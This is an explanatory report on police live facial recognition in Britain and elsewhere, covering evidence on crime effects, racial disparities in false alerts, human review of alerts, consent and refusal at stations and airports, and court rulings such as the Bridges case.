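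Crime may also have moved to nearby areas. Wilding looked at the local figures after the force reported a 12 per cent fall in some crimes in Fairfield, the ward where the cameras are. Crime had risen in one of the areas immediately around the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Chance alone would often produce three rises in six wards, so this doesn't prove displacement. But the fall in Fairfield can't be counted as a fall across Croydon until someone has added up the figures for the neighbouring wards. Statewatch asked the force for its full evaluation, and the force told it to wait for the annual report.

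A better test would not be difficult. The police could list suitable days, send the same number of officers to North End on each, and choose at random which days to switch the cameras on. Comparing arrests and crime on days with and without cameras would separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers. To measure effects that last longer than a day, the force could choose at random which of a group of similar town centres get the cameras, and count crime in the surrounding wards too.

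Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, set out the options such a test should compare: doing nothing, sending officers, watching ordinary CCTV, or adding face recognition. They observed that most research focuses on the software's accuracy and that the assessment of real-world use "has been widely ignored".

Besides the fall in Croydon, the police have credited the technology with helping to reduce homicide in London. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, attributed the city's record low homicide rate to relentless work that included arresting 1,000 more offenders each month and using technology such as live facial recognition. The 962 arrests made using the technology in the year to September 2025 come to about 80 a month, or at most 8 per cent of that increase, and theft was the most common offence. Some of the people arrested were dangerous, and one of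 them might have gone on to kill. But London has few enough homicides that the number varies noticeably from year to year for many reasons, and 80 arrests a month are too few to have a visible effect on it.

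## Who is wrongly flagged, and what happens to them?

The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. Officers stopped six of them and arrested none. In laboratory tests, two products that British police use gave more false alerts for Black people when the threshold for a match was low. At the stricter thresholds police normally choose, false alerts are so rare that the tests can't show whether the difference remains.

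### How one threshold produces unequal errors

If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one ethnic group, that group will get more false alerts at the same threshold. This can happen when developers train the software on too few faces from the group, or when cameras capture less detail in darker skin. A 2019 comparison of 189 algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more likely for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026).

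Suppose two groups each walk past a camera 1,000 times, and the software raises ten false alerts for one group and one for the other. The police then raise the match threshold enough to remove nine in ten false alerts. If the software still errs ten times as often for the worse-affected group, a repeat of the test should give about one false alert for that group and probably none for the other. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, even though people in the worse-affected group would still be falsely flagged ten times as often as people in the other group. They would, however, be flagged much less often than before.

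### What the laboratory tests found

Mansfield's 2023 study of NEC's software followed this pattern. At thresholds below 0.60, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black volunteers. At 0.60, only seven people had false alerts, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The Metropolitan Police told the High Court that the study had found no significant differences by race or gender, and Holgate and Farbey recorded that nobody challenged this. The claim is true at 0.60, the force's threshold until June 2024, but not at lower thresholds.

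The National Physical Laboratory published more detailed figures for Corsight's software in March 2026. The percentages below are false alert rates against the full list of 180,000 pictures, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces.

| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0 |
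| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black people made up 28 per cent of the volunteers, but the rates imply that they had 39 of the 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45. Black women had the highest false alert rate, at 5 per cent. The laboratory found the differences statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below.

At 55 it did not, but there were only seven false alerts. One Black woman appears to have set off five of them, and a Black man and an Asian man set off the other two. If chance alone had picked the three people, at least two would have been Black about 19 per cent of the time. The empty bottom row is also weak evidence, because with about 1,100 passes by Black volunteers it rules out only false alert rates above roughly 1 in 3,700 for a list of 18,000 pictures.

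The laboratory called the software "equitable" at thresholds of 55 and above. It defines a system as equitable if any significant difference between groups would be inconsequential in use, and it used the police standard of one false alert per 1,000 faces as a guide. At a threshold of 50, Black women would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, which the laboratory judged inequitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be 1 in 3,700, which it judged equitable, although the software would be just as uneven between groups. The definition is reasonable as a measure of harm, but a police force can't cite an "equitable" rating as proof that its software treats all faces alike.

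### Why Essex Police stopped scanning

Essex Police use Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the force's cameras in Chelmsford for a University of Cambridge study. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than others. The force said the system recognised about ten more Black people than white people in every 100.

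If the cameras miss more white suspects than Black ones, police will catch a larger share of the Black suspects they are looking for, even if every alert is correct. Raising the threshold may make this worse. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software's recognition rate was 5 percentage points higher for Black men than for white men at a threshold of 45, and 8 points higher at 55. The laboratory did not find the gap at 55 statistically significant, and part of it may have arisen because more Black volunteers attended on the day when the cameras worked best.

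The Cambridge system also misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were Black. A result at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the researchers called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

The force stopped scanning on 26 August 2025. Its own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) attributes the decision to the Cambridge results and three false alerts in nine days. Before those three, the system had raised only one false alert in a year of use, after staff loaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

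Poor pictures explain some of the August errors. The watchlist image behind the 18 August alert was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have rejected it. On 23 August the similarity score was 55.19, barely above the threshold. But on 26 August a passer-by scored 75.46 against a large, side-on photograph of a missing child. No false match in the National Physical Laboratory's test scored above 61, so even a much stricter threshold than any the laboratory considered necessary would not have prevented the 26 August error. The force has since raised the minimum size for faces on the watchlist and in the live video.

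The force had chosen Corsight partly because of its results in American tests. In NIST's figures for 2022, the software falsely matched 11 in 10,000 pairs of Black women and 5 in 10,000 pairs of white women. Jennings describes the difference of 6 in 10,000 as very small, but the error was more than twice as common for Black women. On the British street footage, at a threshold of 40, it was more than 40 times as common. The American results gave little indication of a gap this large, though the versions of the software may differ.

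In an earlier assessment, the force had also promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep errors even between groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explained that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, which scores faces differently.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is hard to reconcile with the four out of six in Cambridge's results, or with the laboratory's figures at lower thresholds. The force checked its past deployments and found no disparity, but four false alerts in 2.6 million faces were too few to reveal one. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists.

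Scanning resumed in April 2026 after the supplier said it had reduced the disparity. The threshold stayed at 55 because the police's chief scientific adviser warned that a higher one would miss more dangerous offenders. There were no false alerts in the next 353,000 faces, according to a company announcement cited in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the old rate, the force would have expected only about one false alert in twice as many faces.

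### Eight out of ten in London

When it became public that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, the Metropolitan Police told the BBC that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. The force promised to keep the matter under review. Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

Ten false alerts are a small sample, but if treated as random, they suggest that Black people's long-run share of false alerts is between 44 and 97 per cent. In the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black, so if the cameras scan a cross-section of the city, the imbalance is far too large to be chance.

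The choice of neighbourhoods probably doesn't explain on its own why eight of ten false alerts fell on Black people. Over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to research led by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, which Computer Weekly reported. In Thornton Heath, one of those areas, 40 per cent of the population is Black. But even if every crowd the police scanned had been 40 per cent Black, there would have been only about a 1 per cent chance of at least eight of ten false alerts falling on Black people.

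The makeup of the watchlist could explain more of the disparity. False matches tend to link people of the same ethnicity, so a Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly flagged when more of the people on the list are Black. Suppose a crowd is 40 per cent Black, 40 per cent white and 20 per cent Asian, and the watchlist is 50 per cent Black, 40 per cent white and 10 per cent Asian. If the software confuses only people of the same group, and does so equally often in each, Black people would receive 53 per cent of the false alerts. Out of ten false alerts, eight or more would involve Black people about 8 per cent of the time.

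So unbiased software could have produced London's figures, but only if Black people were heavily over-represented in both the crowd and the watchlist. Since NEC's software made uneven errors at lower thresholds, some remaining bias is at least as plausible. Ten cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The force could help resolve this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimating that of the crowds. The ICO has recommended that all forces routinely test for bias, including bias from the watchlist.

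The choice of streets and watchlists matters much more for correct alerts, and London had more than 2,000 of those in the same year. Most watchlist pictures are custody photographs, so people from groups that police arrest more often are more likely to be on the list. The biometrics commissioner Tony Eastaugh noted in December 2024 that police also keep and use photographs of people they arrested but never charged. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch has argued that the watchlist is "disproportionately targeted towards ethnic minorities", and that this leads to unequal outcomes whatever the software does.

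The Metropolitan Police say they choose places by crime, not by who lives there. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each by how many crimes happened there, how harmful they were and on how many days they occurred. This is a defensible way to find wanted people, and residents of high-crime areas are often the victims of crime. But it also exposes people in those areas to more scans and more stops, including mistaken ones.

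### Shaun Thompson near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson after their facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station wrongly matched him with his brother. Thompson, who is Black, was on his way home from a volunteer shift with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people to prevent violence. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after an allegation that the brother had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

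According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they let him go after checking the police record on his brother. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*.

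Family resemblance is a particularly difficult source of error because relatives often live near each other as well as looking alike. A wanted man's brother is therefore more likely than most people to walk past a camera used to search for the wanted man. Tests that compare volunteers with strangers' custody photographs barely measure this risk.

The system's threshold was 0.60 that day. After the force raised it to 0.64 in July 2024, false alerts in London fell from one in 33,000 faces in the first eight months of 2024 to about one in 300,000 in the year from September 2024. It is unclear whether the higher threshold would have prevented the system from flagging Thompson.

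The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not give police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone, so a person stopped because of one does not have to answer questions. The force has a similar policy that officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. Thompson's refusal should therefore have had no consequences unless the officers had other reasons to suspect him. They already doubted the match, but he still had to prove that he was not his brother.

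The Metropolitan Police stress that no false alert led to an arrest in the year to September 2025, and that officers spent less than five minutes speaking to each of the six people they stopped. Those stops were evidently much milder than Thompson's. But his would not have counted as an arrest either, so the number of arrests is a poor measure of harm.

### Does a human always decide?

In Britain, a police officer, not the software, decides whether to stop someone. This protects passers-by only if officers can recognise the software's mistakes and are willing to act on their doubts.

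Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Each of 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces judged 12 pairs of good, passport-style photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. In the other three, both photographs showed the same person.

The volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches made at the most lenient setting, where an algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs. They accepted 21 per cent of those made at the strictest setting, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The rate rises because a strict threshold removes the easy mistakes, so the remaining false matches are between people who really do look alike.

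Strict thresholds are still worth having, although human review adds less protection when they are used. At the strictest setting, reviewers accepted two and a half times the share of false matches, but the software produced only about a hundredth as many, so about a fortieth as many would get past both. London's setting is stricter than any in the experiment, since Mansfield's results imply about one false match in 60 million comparisons even at 0.60.

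The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, so a cautious reviewer would let many wanted people go. At the strictest setting, they accepted almost twice the share of false matches from some algorithms as from others, though the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force could therefore look for software whose mistakes are easier for its staff to spot.

Police operators may have training, but they work with blurrier pictures than the volunteers did, have little time, and know that the software has already found a match. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately withheld that information from the volunteers because it can bias people towards agreeing. The volunteers also saw three times as many pairs showing different people as matching pairs, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

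In the Metropolitan Police trials that the University of Essex observed, operators accepted 14 of the 30 false alerts (47 per cent) as matches. This is more than twice the average rate at the experiment's strictest setting, although the early software made cruder mistakes. Fussey and Murray, who observed the trials, described a "presumption to intervene", with officers tending to approach anyone the system flagged.

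Operators do not seem to reject many more false alerts now. London's cameras raised 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and officers had contact with the person flagged in eight of those cases. Even if officers had recognised the other four as mistakes from the pictures, the check would have prevented only a third of the potential wrongful stops. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that human review reliably catches errors.

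One reason may be that an alert changes how an officer sees a person. Officers ordinarily form a suspicion after noticing someone themselves. In a 2021 paper that Computer Weekly describes, the sociologists Fussey, Davies and Innes argue that with face recognition the suspicion starts with the computer, and officers then interpret its suggestion. The technology has "a framing and priming role" in how officers come to suspect someone.

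Under the Metropolitan Police's policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but "the general expectation" is that officers will approach the person. There is a sensible case for this, because a short conversation can settle whether a match is correct when comparing two photographs can't. But it makes the conversation the main safeguard, and an innocent person has already been stopped by then.

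In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens proposed to a House of Lords committee that police record how often, and when, officers decide not to follow the system. This would be a useful check, and forces could also plant false matches to see how many their operators reject.

### What can a wrongly flagged person do?

People wrongly stopped by police can complain to the force, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about the use of their data, or sue. The ICO can investigate a force and order changes, but it can't award compensation. A court can award it, but suing takes time and usually requires a lawyer.

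Thompson went to court in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. Within three weeks of the stop, the Metropolitan Police had decided to review the policy then in force, and they replaced it that September. In December the force agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and he and Carlo withdrew their claims about the old policy. The two then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026.

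Few people will have a campaign group's director as a witness, and police normally delete the watchlist within a day and the video within a month. It therefore helps anyone who wants to complain to note the time, place and officers involved, and to ask the force at once to keep the records. People whom the system flags but officers don't approach will probably never know, so they can't complain.

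A settlement doesn't prevent another false alert, either. Thompson has said he is scared of being wrongly identified again, and the system could match him to his brother again as long as his brother is on a watchlist. Officers could keep a written note of the earlier mistake, but the police would probably have to store Thompson's face as well for the software to tell the brothers apart automatically.

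## Can people consent to being scanned, or refuse?

People in a crowd can't give valid consent to live facial recognition, because the software has to scan each face before it can identify who has agreed. British police rely on legal powers rather than consent, and use signs to notify people of the scanning. Anyone who objects can only try to stay out of the camera's view. Airports can offer a real choice, because staff can check passports by eye instead, but they have not always offered it properly.

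### What counts as consent?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Britain's version of it, normally forbid organisations to identify people from biometric data, but explicit consent is one of the exceptions. In *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, said that consent at airports has to be informed, specific and freely given, and that people must be able to withdraw it easily at any time. The opinion doesn't cover police or border checks, but these conditions come from the general law, so they are a fair guide to what consent to a crowd scan would require.

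To give informed consent, a passer-by would have to know who is scanning, why, and what will happen to the data before the camera captures their face. A notice with a QR code can provide this information to people who stop to read it, but most people on a concourse don't stop. The EDPB also warns that people may be less aware of face recognition, and of its risks, when it works at a distance and they play no active part.

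Consent to one purpose doesn't cover another. The railway watchlist includes suspects in serious crimes as well as people on bail whom police may only want to check on. Someone willing to help police find a rapist may not want to help them check bail conditions, but people can't agree to one and refuse the other by walking across the concourse.

Consent is not freely given if refusing puts a person at too great a disadvantage. The EDPB gives significantly longer delays as an example, and also rules out rewards for agreeing. It suggests that designers avoid putting social pressure on people who refuse, for instance by making sure that their choice doesn't hold up other passengers. Consent from a commuter who would miss a train by refusing the scan does not meet that standard.

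Withdrawing consent has almost no practical effect in a crowd scan. The software deletes the template of a face that raises no alert before the person could change their mind, and someone whose face does raise an alert can hardly end the encounter with an officer by withdrawing consent.

Consent to biometric identification must also be explicit. Walking past a sign does not meet this requirement, because the person may agree, may object but be in a hurry, or may not have seen the sign.

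The EDPB considers it essential that cameras don't scan anyone who hasn't explicitly consented, and suggests separate, clearly marked lanes. Such lanes can work at a boarding gate. They wouldn't help police find wanted people on a high street, because those people would choose the lane without cameras.

### Why police don't ask

British law gives police a basis for scanning other than consent, because a search for wanted people would be useless if those people could decline it. Police get their general power to prevent and detect crime largely from the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them process biometric data without consent when this is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets one of several further conditions. British Transport Police say their scans comply with that act, the Human Rights Act 1998 and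 the Equality Act 2010. It is for the courts to decide whether the powers extend as far as the police believe.

A sign beside a police camera makes the operation overt and allows people to avoid the scan, ask questions or complain. It doesn't serve as a consent form, and a person who ignores it hasn't given up any rights. The sign also doesn't make the scan lawful if the police lack the power to carry it out.

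This also means that the police can't rely much on the common argument that people who walk past the cameras have accepted them. They have to show that scanning everyone is necessary, whatever passers-by think.

### Could consent ever be valid?

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue that no improvement in signs or forms would solve the problem. They build on *Consentability* by the legal scholar Nancy Kim, who treats consent as valuable because it protects people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. On this view, a permission that doesn't serve autonomy isn't valid consent, even if someone signed it.

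Selinger and Hartzog also argue that people can't know what they would be agreeing to, because the individual risks of facial surveillance are "impossibly opaque". A passenger at Euston might learn the length of the watchlist and the threshold, but not what the police will use the cameras for in five years. Kim adds that people have limited capacity to weigh such decisions even when they have the information, and that technology can change faster than the law meant to protect them.

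Finally, Selinger and Hartzog argue that even consent given with a perfect understanding of the risks would conflict with people's shared interests, including an interest in obscurity. Obscurity is the protection people get from being hard to find or recognise, even when they are not hidden. Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* gives Hartzog's example of someone who would never complain about the boss in a small office but might do so in a crowded restaurant, where the boss is unlikely to be. If enough people accept face recognition in restaurants, those who never agreed to it lose that protection too.

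The claim about opaque risks is the weaker part of the argument. Patients consent to operations whose risks they only roughly understand, and some uses of face recognition can be explained in a sentence. The claim about collective interests is much stronger for cameras in public places, because a camera on a concourse cannot scan only the people who agree to it. It is less convincing for a passport gate next to a staffed desk. Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of consent there as well, and in a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even benign uses make people accept more dangerous ones. This prediction needs evidence from places where such gates have become common.

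One good argument for police scanning is that people in public already show their faces to everyone, and an officer who recognises a wanted man doesn't need his permission to look at him. But being seen is different from being identified, and the legal scholar Brown observes that people expect strangers not to be able to identify them as they go about their day. Kaplan (2023) argues in *To be a face in the crowd* that face recognition changes the ethics of video surveillance because the footage stops being anonymous and an operator can combine it into detailed profiles.

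Kaplan's objection applies much more strongly to a camera network that names everyone or records their movements than to one that only checks faces against a watchlist. British Transport Police say that people who are not on a watchlist "cannot be identified". If the software works as described, a scan leaves the obscurity of most passers-by intact, because the police never learn who they are.

Immediate deletion of unmatched templates strengthens the police's case, since nobody can leak or misuse a deleted template. But Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that the law is wrong to ignore each small intrusion, because people get used to being watched and then expect less privacy. Deletion also leaves the cameras in place, and police could load a different kind of watchlist without passers-by noticing.

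The strongest objection to an argument from consent is that much policing goes ahead without it. Police don't ask a suspect's permission to make an arrest, and drivers don't agree to speed cameras. Selinger and Hartzog could accept this, because they argue that consent can't justify the scanning, which leaves open whether something else can. Hartzog thinks nothing can and wants a ban, but that position needs further arguments about harm. An arrest requires a reason to suspect a particular person, whereas a crowd scan searches everyone to find a few. Airport baggage checks also search everyone, and most people accept them. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on what the scan achieves and how tightly the law limits it.

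### What happens to people who refuse?

British Transport Police promise alternative routes for people who prefer not to enter the recognition zone. But their advance listing for the Euston scan gave only the station and the date, so a passenger who wanted to avoid the cameras would have had to stay away from the station all day or look for the signs on arrival.

A detour to avoid scanning is a small burden for someone who has time and can walk easily, but a larger one for a wheelchair user who depends on a particular lift or a parent with a pushchair and four minutes to catch a train. Scanning is likely to be harder to avoid on the Underground, where the passages often offer few alternative routes.

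So far, people have been able to avoid temporary scanning on most days. The railway force held 18 deployments in six months, so few commuters would have met the cameras often. But people who work beside the fixed cameras in Croydon can't take another route to work. They may pass the cameras hundreds of times a year, though police switch them on only for some operations.

Avoiding the camera can also attract police attention. On 31 January 2019, during a Metropolitan Police trial in Romford, east London, a man pulled his clothing over the lower part of his face as he walked past. Officers stopped him and photographed him anyway. He swore at them, and they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour, while a BBC crew filmed the argument.

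He was fined for his behaviour, since covering his face was not an offence. But the argument began because officers stopped him for covering it. Avoiding the scan led to a police photograph, a fine and a much longer encounter than the scan would have caused. An alternative route gives people little choice if police regard avoiding the scan as suspicious.

A wanted man and a privacy campaigner may both turn back at a sign announcing face scanning, and an officer can't tell which is which. If police ignore everyone who turns back, anyone who reads the sign can escape the scan. But if they question all of these people, nobody can refuse without giving up some of the privacy they were trying to protect. A force that advertises alternative routes has in effect chosen to let some wanted people get away, and it should tell its officers so.

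### Scanning that nobody announced

People can't avoid cameras they don't know about. In three well-known cases (Tampa, London and New Orleans), people learned about the scanning from newspapers.

At the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, in January 2001, police and technology companies used cameras at the stadium entrances to compare spectators' faces with a file of known offenders. The St. Petersburg Times revealed the scheme a few days after the game. The software had reportedly picked out 19 people, mostly with records of minor offences, and police arrested none of them. Tampa police then tried face recognition openly, with signs, in the nightlife district of Ybor City, but gave it up in 2003 after it had led to no arrests.

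The Financial Times reported in August 2019 that the private owners of a 67-acre estate beside King's Cross station in London were using face recognition on people who walked through its streets and squares. The owners then said that two cameras had used the software between May 2016 and March 2018, and that they had dropped plans for a new system. The Metropolitan Police at first denied involvement, but later admitted supplying pictures of seven people and apologised.

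The estate looks like any other part of the city, so visitors had no reason to think that different rules might apply. Nobody could have consented to a scheme that the owners had not disclosed. People also lost the chance to complain, as the public heard of the scheme more than a year after the cameras stopped using the software. A private landowner doesn't have police powers and has to find some other legal basis for scanning.

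Police in New Orleans may have secretly broken the city's own rules on face recognition. A 2022 ordinance allowed them to use the technology to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report its use to the city council. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had received live alerts for about two years from cameras run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit. More than 200 of its cameras checked passing faces against a watchlist. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

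Residents would have struggled to find this out by looking. In 2021, The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched* described the city's surveillance as a changing patchwork of tools belonging to city departments, semi-independent agencies and private non-profits. One woman learned of a police camera in 2018 because it was flashing red and blue above the community garden she managed. Even with a camera that conspicuous, people can't see which software is processing its pictures.

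The pause stopped the alerts to police but left the private cameras in place. In August, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026) still described New Orleans as a city where face recognition cameras and police drones watch everyone. That month the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In September the city turned down money from a 300-million-dollar federal programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”* (2026). Residents cannot learn from either decision which cameras are searching their faces.

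### Refusing a face scan at an American airport

At American airports, the right to refuse depends on the checkpoint and the traveller's citizenship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the security checks, photographs travellers and compares the picture with their identity document. Travellers can decline and have an officer check the document instead. Miller (2026) reported in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that this was still the case on 29 November 2026, and expected almost nobody to suffer major repercussions for refusing.

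Many travellers may not know they can refuse the TSA's face scan. The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026) reports that a federal oversight board found in May 2025 that the agency doesn't clearly tell people they have a choice. In a queue, with an officer pointing at a camera, most people will probably do what everyone in front of them did. Liang's *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026) reported in September that the scanning is also spreading, with new TSA gates that check faces automatically.

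Even travellers who know they have a choice lack information they need to choose well. Cope and Ladun (2026) explain in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, but the details are classified. This fits Selinger and Hartzog's claim about opaque risks unusually well, because the government knows of a particular danger to people who agree to be scanned, and those people can't find out what it is.

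The rules are stricter at the border, where a different agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), is in charge. Since 26 December 2025 CBP may require every foreigner to be photographed on entering or leaving the country, under DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025). The rule covers children under 14 and people over 79, whom earlier rules exempted. It also covers permanent residents, who can't opt out however long they have lived in America. Foreigners who refuse may be denied entry or found in violation of their immigration status, according to NTD's *DHS Expands Facial Recognition to All US Ports of Entry*.

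American citizens may refuse and have an officer or airline employee inspect their passport instead. The agency deletes citizens' photographs within 12 hours, whereas the government can keep those of foreigners for up to 75 years, according to Identity Week's *DHS issues final rule to expand biometric entry/exit*. DHS has no plans to make the scans compulsory for citizens "at this time", but it complains that running two processes affects security and waiting times. The exemption is a policy, so a later government could try to end it.

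DHS acknowledges complaints from citizens who say that, after they declined a scan, staff sent them for a second inspection or told them they couldn't board. It also accepts that some places lacked adequate signs. If these accounts are accurate, those citizens were penalised for using their right to refuse, which would make the choice unfree by the European standard.

A citizen who declines to be photographed at the gate may still be in the system, because the border agency may already have made a template of their face from an older picture. For air passengers, the agency uses the passenger list to prepare a gallery of these templates in advance, drawing on pictures from passport and visa applications and earlier border checks. It then compares each live photograph with the gallery.

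### Milan Linate and the European rules

European regulators have mainly been concerned with who controls the biometric template, the data used to recognise a person's face. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered four ways airports and airlines could use face recognition to move passengers who agree to it through airports faster.

| Where the template is stored | Who controls access | Type of comparison | EDPB's view |
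|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's own device | Passenger | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| Airport database, encrypted | Passenger, who alone holds the key | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| Airport database, encrypted | Airport operator | One-to-many | Not acceptable |
| Cloud storage, encrypted | Airline or its supplier | One-to-many | Not acceptable |

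Consent doesn't make the last two lawful, because the law still requires the processing to be necessary and proportionate. The EDPB reasoned that airports could shorten queues in less intrusive ways, and that a breach of a central database could let criminals identify passengers elsewhere. It also said that airports shouldn't introduce biometric identity checks where the law doesn't require an identity check.

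Milan's Linate airport started a service called FaceBoarding on 7 May 2024, about two weeks before the EDPB adopted its opinion. Passengers of two airlines could register their face, identity document and boarding pass at a kiosk or in an app, then go through security and boarding without showing papers. The operator, SEA Milan Airports, stresses that the service was voluntary.

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, inspected the system in July 2025 and ordered a provisional halt that September. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 settembre 2025* (2025) found that the operator stored all the templates unencrypted in its own central system, although the privacy notice said that the templates of people who registered through the app stayed only on their phones. Because the notice was false, even passengers who willingly signed up through the app had not given informed consent.

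About nine in ten of those who registered chose the long-term programme, which kept their template until the end of the year, over registering for a single flight. Frequent flyers had an obvious reason to do so, but this option exposed users' data for longest, and the app's users chose it after being given false information about where their data was stored.

The more serious problem for consent involved passengers who had not registered. The three FaceBoarding gates were open to everyone, and the system photographed each person who used them and computed a template before it could tell whether they had signed up. The operator argued that signs warned passengers about this and that it deleted unregistered people's templates in less than 1.5 seconds. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026) rejected both arguments and found that the system had processed these passengers' biometric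 data without a legal basis, even if only for a moment.

Passengers at a British station get much the same two protections, a sign and near-instant deletion. The ruling undermines the idea that a face template doesn't matter legally if it exists for only a second. It doesn't make police scans unlawful, though, because police have powers that an airport operator lacks.

In its final decision, the Garante declared the service unlawful but ordered no further corrective measures, because the operator had stopped it on 16 September 2025 and deleted all the data by 8 October. The published text omits one of the orders, so it doesn't show whether there was a fine. By the end of July 2025, 24,550 people had registered, out of about 3.3 million passengers on the routes concerned. The Garante used 24,550 as the number of people affected, although it counts only those who had agreed to face recognition.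 It did not estimate in either of its decisions how many others had their faces scanned at the three gates without agreeing to it.

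## What have the courts decided?

British judges have allowed police to scan crowds openly if published rules limit whom they look for and where they put the cameras. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to find a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. Judges in Buenos Aires stopped a citywide system that had searched for thousands of people who were not on the official list. No court in India or the United States appears to have decided whether police may scan a crowd against a watchlist. Most of the rulings concern the rules for scanning, and very few weigh its benefits against its effect on people the police are not looking for.

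### Bridges and the Cardiff scans

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, worked with the campaign group Liberty to bring the first court case about British police using live facial recognition. He believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, while he was Christmas shopping in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer stopped him.

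His main argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference passes two independent tests. It must be "in accordance with the law", which means clear, published rules must prevent officials from using the power arbitrarily. It must also be proportionate.

The High Court ruled against Bridges in September 2019. It accepted that scanning interferes with Article 8 rights even when the software deletes a person's template almost at once, because the template is unique to that person in a way an ordinary photograph is not. But it found that data protection law, a government code of practice and the force's own policies gave enough protection. Bridges won permission to appeal that November, and according to the Law Gazette, Lord Justice Singh saw a "real prospect of success" on all of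 Bridges's grounds.

The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points in August 2020. It found first that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. Officers could list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could have covered almost anyone, and no document set criteria for choosing a location.

The second point concerned the data protection impact assessment, a document in which an organisation must identify the risks of its data processing and explain how it will reduce them. The force had written its assessment assuming that the scans complied with Article 8. Since they did not, the court held that the force had not properly assessed the risks to the people it scanned.

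The third was the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. The force breached it by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias, as Panopticon's *AI and Policing* explains. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it ruled that the supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force from checking. Mansfield's 2023 study supplied the kind of evidence that had been missing.

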